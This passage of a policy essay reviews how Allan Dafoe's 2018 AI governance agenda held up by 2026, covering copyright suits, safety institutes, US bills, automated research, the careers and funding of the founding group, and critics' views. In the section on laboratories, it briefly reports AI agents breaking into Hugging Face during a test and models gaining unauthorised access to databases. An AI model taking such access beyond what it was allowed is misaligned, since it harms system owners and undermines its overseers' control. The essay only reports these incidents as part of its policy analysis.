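Dafoe was interested in competition between companies, so he asked whether they were patenting their AI innovations or keeping them as trade secrets. He did not ask who owned the material that AI would learn from, although the data overhang he described consisted largely of other people's writing.

Authors, newspapers and artists have since sued many leading developers. In June 2025 a US federal judge, William Alsup, ruled that Anthropic had been entitled to train its models on books but not to build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on.

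Dafoe's omission of copyright is easy to defend, since he was writing about extreme risks. But copyright affects things he wanted to measure. It puts a price on training data, one of the main inputs to AI progress, and fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason to disclose less about that data.

### Government testing institutes

Dafoe considered four bodies for keeping rivals to an agreement, all of them international. He did not ask what a national government would need to judge a company's model for itself. The United Kingdom set up the first AI safety institute in November 2023, and the United States followed with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An institute can run the same tests on competing companies' models. It can also draw on classified knowledge that companies do not have, for instance about nuclear weapons.

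The British and American institutes still depend on companies to give them access to models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills before the US Congress would change that. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a model's release. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave the testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before the companies used them internally.

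New York is also building its own institute. The Paypers reports that a centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced systems and help a new state office review the frameworks that companies submit. If the office has enough expert staff, the two would do some of the checking that laws such as SB 53 rely on.

### Dafoe's scenario and the laboratories of 2026

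Dafoe opened his agenda with a scenario in which a laboratory expects to reach superhuman abilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months. In 2026, laboratories reported their most striking progress in two of the areas he named, cyber-operations and AI research.

In cyber-operations, models now largely have the expected ability. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model could reach the critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A few human experts can do this too, so Astra's rating does not prove that it is superhuman, but no human team can work on thousands of systems at once. *Trust but Verify* notes that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, citing models that exploited unknown flaws and gained unauthorised access to databases.

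Automated research is further behind. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is within Dafoe's window. It has reasons to sound confident, since it needs investors to fund the attempt.

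The same month, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervised the work. Even if the work Claude led took no time, the remaining 74% would take as long as before, so research and development overall would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

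In a footnote, Dafoe gave the condition for runaway progress as an "autoregressive parameter persistently above 1". Suppose each improvement in AI leads to one *a* times as large in the next generation. If *a* is 0.8, the improvements shrink and add up to five times the first one. If *a* is 1.2, they keep growing, and the tenth after the first is about six times its size. Anthropic's 26% is a share of the work and does not show whether *a* is above or below 1. Policymakers would most like to know *a*, but no laboratory has published a reliable estimate.

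The events of 2026 also differ from the scenario in that several laboratories are at this stage together and discuss it in public. Some of the danger has appeared earlier than Dafoe's questions about deployment plans suggest. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before OpenAI had released the model to anyone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, accordingly covers research and internal use as well as release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

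Later that month, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman's proposal for limits on superintelligence. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that the first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Perplexity is easy to measure, but it depends on the text that the testers choose. A developer can also make a model better at hacking or research by letting it practise those tasks, without improving its perplexity. Perplexity would therefore be a poor indicator by the standards of Dafoe's appendix, which is presumably why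 OpenAI wants to combine it with other tests.

The SAFE AI Act is the first federal bill to directly address automated research, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' abilities and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let the agency ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would begin 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it this month, they would start in June 2028, three months after OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher.

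## Why some questions carried over and others did not

Congress now has bills on automated AI research, which Dafoe mentioned in 2018, and on government testing of companies' models, which he did not mention. Some of the questions he and his colleagues asked have also lasted much better than others. A question may have lasted for any of five reasons: it concerned something countable, lawyers or diplomats already had a tool for addressing it, companies had a commercial reason to take it up, it did not depend on one theory of how AI would develop, or the people who asked it moved into jobs where they could act on it.

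### Comparing the cases

The table applies these explanations to the eight questions that people usually score. It leaves out careers. The same small group worked on nearly all the questions, so their later jobs cannot explain why one question did better than another.

| Question | Countable | Existing tool | Commercial reason | Holds under several theories of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
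| Publication | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Racing | No | No | No | Yes |
| Verification | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Benefit-sharing | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| A single dominant power | No | Partly | No | No |
| Ideal governance | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Rules for superintelligence | No | No | No | No |

These entries are judgements, and eight cases are too few to establish a cause. But each explanation fits at least one case badly, which helps to show its limits.

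Countability best explains why questions about computing power lasted, because a legislator can write a number of operations into a law. Dafoe took a similar view of research, advising people to look for tractable questions, including those that reduce to "resolvable questions of fact". Countability is least useful for explaining why questions about publication lasted. OpenAI could count GPT-2's parameters but not the harm that people might do with the model, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of a judgement about its hacking ability. Both companies changed their practice without a number to guide them. Countability is therefore a good guide to which questions will produce numerical rules, which is nearly true by definition, but a much weaker guide to which will last.

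An existing legal tool seems to matter more for turning a question into binding law than for keeping people asking it. American officials used export licences to control chips, Illinois borrowed the annual audit from finance, and the attorneys general who bargained with OpenAI relied on charity law. Racing fits existing tools worst, because no law requires competitors to slow down together. Competition law may even forbid it, since an agreement to delay products can look like a cartel. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined this problem under European law in 2021, using OpenAI's promise to assist a rival as one example. People still ask about races and companies have changed their policies because of them, but no government has written a binding rule to stop one.

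Commercial interest explains company policy better than it explains law. Companies had an obvious commercial reason to stop publishing their methods and sell access to their models. The rules on computing power are the most detailed to come out of any of the questions, but commercial interest does not explain them, because the export controls cost Nvidia sales and the government's motive was mainly military. The commercial explanation also fits poorly with Dafoe's advice that researchers should prefer neglected questions. He thought a question was more likely to be neglected if it did not "directly and exclusively" add to somebody's profit or power, so anyone who followed his advice would have chosen questions that companies had little reason to answer.

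One explanation is that questions lasted if they mattered under several theories of AI. Brundage, one of the founding group, makes this case in *The Launch of AVERI*, which introduces the nonprofit he now runs, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. He argues that companies should not be the only ones to check their own safety work, whether AI is a normal technology like electricity or something much more dangerous, and says he would be pessimistic about audits if they required everyone to agree about AI. The singleton question supports this explanation, since it lost ground when fewer researchers expected AI to advance in a sudden leap. Ideal governance counts against it, because good institutions would be useful whether AI arrived quickly or slowly, yet this question has faded more clearly than any other. It more likely faded because nobody had a deadline for answering it,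 whereas Californian legislators had to choose a compute threshold before they could pass their bill.

None of this explains the timing. European legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, and the White House accord followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Brundage asked several AI systems to estimate how much outside scrutiny different technologies had received over time. He concluded that scrutiny usually rises slowly over decades or jumps after an incident that kills many people, though he warned readers not to take the details seriously. He considers AI an exception because scrutiny of it has grown quickly without such an incident.

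### Where the founding group went

Several people Dafoe thanked in 2018 now have considerable influence over AI. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, now runs Anthropic. Chris Olah co-founded Anthropic with him, and Jan Leike and Holden Karnofsky, who also commented on the agenda, joined it later. Dafoe is Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI's *Team*. Brundage led the policy research and AGI readiness teams at OpenAI before he founded his nonprofit, according to *Miles Brundage* by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank.

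Jade Leung has risen furthest in government. She helped found GovAI and then became governance lead at OpenAI, according to GovAI's *Jade Leung*. She is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* announced that she would also advise the Prime Minister, reporting directly to him.

Helen Toner worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, then studied Chinese AI in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate. In 2019 she joined the new Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025) credits her with shaping its research agenda from the start, and CSET's *Helen Toner* now gives her title as executive director. She was also on OpenAI's board, as an old OECD profile notes. In November 2023 she and three other directors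 dismissed Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. Her board seat gave her formal power over one of the most important AI companies, but she could not use that power against the wishes of its employees and investors.

The Windfall Clause is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that questions reached practice through researchers' careers. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who is now director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, proposed it with Leung, Dafoe and others. O'Keefe and Leung both worked at OpenAI, and Dafoe went to DeepMind, but neither company is known to have signed the clause. OpenAI later dropped its profit cap.

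People in influential posts also worked on problems that were not on the 2018 list. In a July 2024 biography, Dafoe wrote that he oversaw DeepMind's work on dangerous-capability evaluations, which were not in his agenda. Leung's institute devotes much of its effort to the same kind of test. Brundage is the clearest example of continuity, since he worked on a long report on verification in 2020 and then moved to an organisation devoted to it. The others seem to have brought general judgement and useful contacts to their jobs, and then worked on whatever the technology required.

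Dafoe's list of thanks is also weak evidence of influence because he asked well-placed people for comments, some of whom would have had influence over AI without him. Amodei, for example, was already working on safety at a leading laboratory. We also remember the people who became prominent and forget the rest of the list of about forty, which includes several professors with no direct power over policy. A fair test would follow everyone on the list and comparable researchers with no link to it. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* shows that such a test is feasible, since it compiles the careers of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including GovAI's. But it covers a later generation and has no comparison group.

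### Who paid for the questions

Most of the money came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. It awarded the Future of Humanity Institute £13.3 million in 2018, while the Future of Life Institute gave $276,000, according to GovAI. By 2020 Open Philanthropy had committed $114.8 million since 2015 to projects on the risks of advanced AI.

The largest known grant in this period went to a research center in Washington. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes a grant of $55 million over five years, nearly half of that total, to start CSET. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, is another of the people Dafoe thanked. CSET reported that a further $42 million brought its funds to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Open Philanthropy also funded a technology policy fellowship. It reported that the 15 members of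 the first class worked on AI or biosecurity in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks.

CSET is the best evidence that money and careers together affected a rule. *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019) named CSET's first director as Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Matheny joined the Biden White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security. Saif Khan, who had studied the semiconductor supply chain at CSET, also joined the administration, which introduced its chip controls in October 2022. But American officials had worried about Chinese access to advanced chips for years, and the Trump administration had already restricted sales to Huawei. CSET may have made the controls better informed without causing them.

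Steady funding helps to explain why researchers kept asking the founders' questions, but not why some questions did better than others. Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, said Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped convince him to take AI risk seriously. If a rich supporter were enough for a question to do well, the questions most closely tied to that book should have done best. Instead, the largest grant paid for research on national security, much of it about technology that already existed.

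### Foresight, vocabulary or breadth

Oxford made the strongest official claim for the group's influence. In the University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study for the UK's 2021 assessment of university research, it argued that the Future of Humanity Institute had changed public understanding and policy. It pointed to three British parliamentary bodies:

- The House of Commons science committee recommended a standing commission on AI after hearing Owen Cotton-Barratt, one of the institute's researchers, in 2016.
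- A House of Lords committee heard Bostrom in 2017. It recommended more money for doctoral students and said that applicants for AI research grants should show awareness of how others might misuse their work.
- A cross-party group of members of parliament cited Dafoe when it recommended giving more attention to AI policy abroad.

The university also reported that OpenAI had promised to adopt several recommendations from a report on verification to which the institute's researchers contributed.

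These claims are specific enough to check, but they are modest. Committees recommend far more than governments carry out, and none of the three recommendations concerns computing power, racing or benefit-sharing. The University of Oxford also had an interest in the result, since the assessment affects how much public money a university receives. Much of Oxford's case rests on the reach of *Superintelligence*, which had sold more than 250,000 copies. Oxford supports its claims with six research outputs, and Dafoe's agenda is not among them. The period covered ends in December 2020, before any of the main AI laws. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024.

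The founders may have seen the problems coming, but the evidence is mixed. Their more specific predictions are the best evidence of foresight, because almost anyone could have predicted that AI would raise safety questions. One such prediction was the 2018 warning that developers might cite misuse to justify commercial secrecy, which OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4 came close to confirming. But Tim Hwang, who was outside the Oxford group, made the clearest prediction about chips and trade policy. The founders also had notable failures, such as Dafoe's emphasis on races between states and his guess that AI advisers would come late.

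Another reading is that the agendas supplied the words in which officials now think, so policy resembles the agendas whether or not they were right about the problems. In its announcement about Leung, the UK government said she would help the country prepare for "transformative AI". Dafoe used the term in 2018 and credited a similar definition to an essay that Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2016. We can trace the phrase from a grant-maker to a research agenda to the job description of a Prime Minister's adviser. GovAI (2026) claims more broadly, in a job advertisement, that its 2018 agenda "helped define and shape" the field. But officials can adopt a term without the questions behind it. Trump's order on vocabulary, for example, adopted "Super Intelligence" and defined it to include ordinary software.

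The least flattering reading is that any agenda this broad would score hits. Dafoe wrote in his preface that he had attempted to be comprehensive. Suppose that each of the eight questions had the same chance q of lasting, independently of the others. The chance that at least five would last is

sum, for k from 5 to 8, of C(8, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(8 − k)

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to pick k questions from eight. If 60% of sensible questions about AI policy from those years lasted, an ordinary list would do this well 59% of the time. If only 30% lasted, it would do so 6% of the time. The usual score of five out of eight therefore says very little until somebody measures q. The score is also generous, because people chose these eight questions in hindsight from an agenda that contains many more.

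A 2017 guide to AI policy by Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, offers a rough comparison. It had five main headings: justice and equity, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy and power, and taxation and the displacement of labour. People still argue about all five, and at least the first four have shaped a law or a contract. For example, New York City passed a law in 2021 that requires companies to audit automated hiring tools for bias. Calo was sceptical about catastrophic AI, yet his list did at least as well as Dafoe's, which suggests that q was high. But he had no heading for computing power or for checking agreements between rivals, so breadth alone does not explain why the founders raised those subjects.

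### Two criticisms of what the field chose

Calo also warned that attention to an AI apocalypse could distract policymakers from more immediate harms. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of language models, made a similar argument in March 2023 in response to a Future of Life Institute open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. They said that hypothetical risks drew attention away from the exploitation of workers, the use of other people's data, and the concentration of power in a few companies. Politico reported later that year that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told Politico that this steered lawmakers towards distant dangers and might favour the leading companies.

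These critics can point to a gap in the founders' work. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Gebru tested three companies' systems for identifying gender from photographs. The systems were wrong up to 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men. All three companies soon released new versions with smaller gaps in accuracy. This was an independent audit of commercial AI, published two years before Brundage and his co-authors recommended such audits. Any account that credits the founding group with today's auditing laws should also credit researchers who worked on discrimination.

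It is harder to show that one concern crowded out the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants who read about existential risks from AI became more worried about them but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. But the experiments measured public worry, and the two concerns may still compete for a senator's staff time or a grant-maker's budget, which are limited. Europe's AI Act covers both hiring software and catastrophic risks. Dafoe argued in his defence that near-term security problems often look like "lite" versions of later ones, so solving them could prepare people for the harder cases. That argument is persuasive for autonomous weapons but much less so for biased hiring, which he barely discussed.

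Other researchers think the field became too practical. Karnofsky wrote in 2022 that ideal governance deserved more study, partly because an AI company might one day need an unusual structure to handle great power responsibly. MacAskill and Moorhouse have since argued that some early decisions about AI will be hard to reverse. Altman's dismissal supports their view. OpenAI had given a nonprofit board the power to put its mission ahead of profit, but had not worked out how the board could use that power when employees and investors objected. Dafoe had hoped that companies would test institutions while the stakes were low, but by 2023 nobody had learned enough from such tests.

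Researchers may have dropped these questions for good reasons, though. A scholar who studied compute thresholds could check a result and show it to a legislator within a year, whereas one who designed a world constitution had no way to tell whether it would work. More funding would not have removed that difficulty, but it might have paid for work on narrower versions of the question, such as how a nonprofit board can control a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

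### What evidence would settle the dispute

To test the founders' foresight, we would need dated predictions with probabilities that we could score against other people's. Dafoe helped collect forecasts about AI's abilities, but the founders published hardly any about policy. They mostly wrote questions, which cannot be scored as right or wrong.

Evidence of influence should appear in the records of the people who drafted the rules. The key facts are who proposed the thresholds of 10^26 operations in Biden's executive order and 10^25 in the European AI Act, which alternatives officials considered, and whose papers they had read. Interviews with former officials could supply some of this, although people tend to exaggerate their own part. The public can start requesting Biden's presidential records in January 2030, five years after he left office, but some will stay closed for longer.

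If officials in countries with fewer links to the group adopted the same rules, they were probably responding to the problems themselves. China's 2023 rules for generative AI services contain no compute threshold, which slightly favours the view that the idea of thresholds spread through a network of Western researchers. But Chinese companies had less access to powerful chips, so their government had different reasons to regulate. China also had some links to the group. Bostrom spoke at a major AI conference there in 2017, according to the University of Oxford, and Brian Tse, whom Dafoe thanked, now runs Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China.

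Breadth would be the easiest explanation to test. Someone could remove the authors' names from several lists of AI policy questions from 2016 to 2018 and ask people unfamiliar with the lists to judge which questions later shaped a rule or practice. Calo's guide, the White House's 2016 report on the future of AI and Dafoe's agenda are all public, but nobody is known to have made the comparison.
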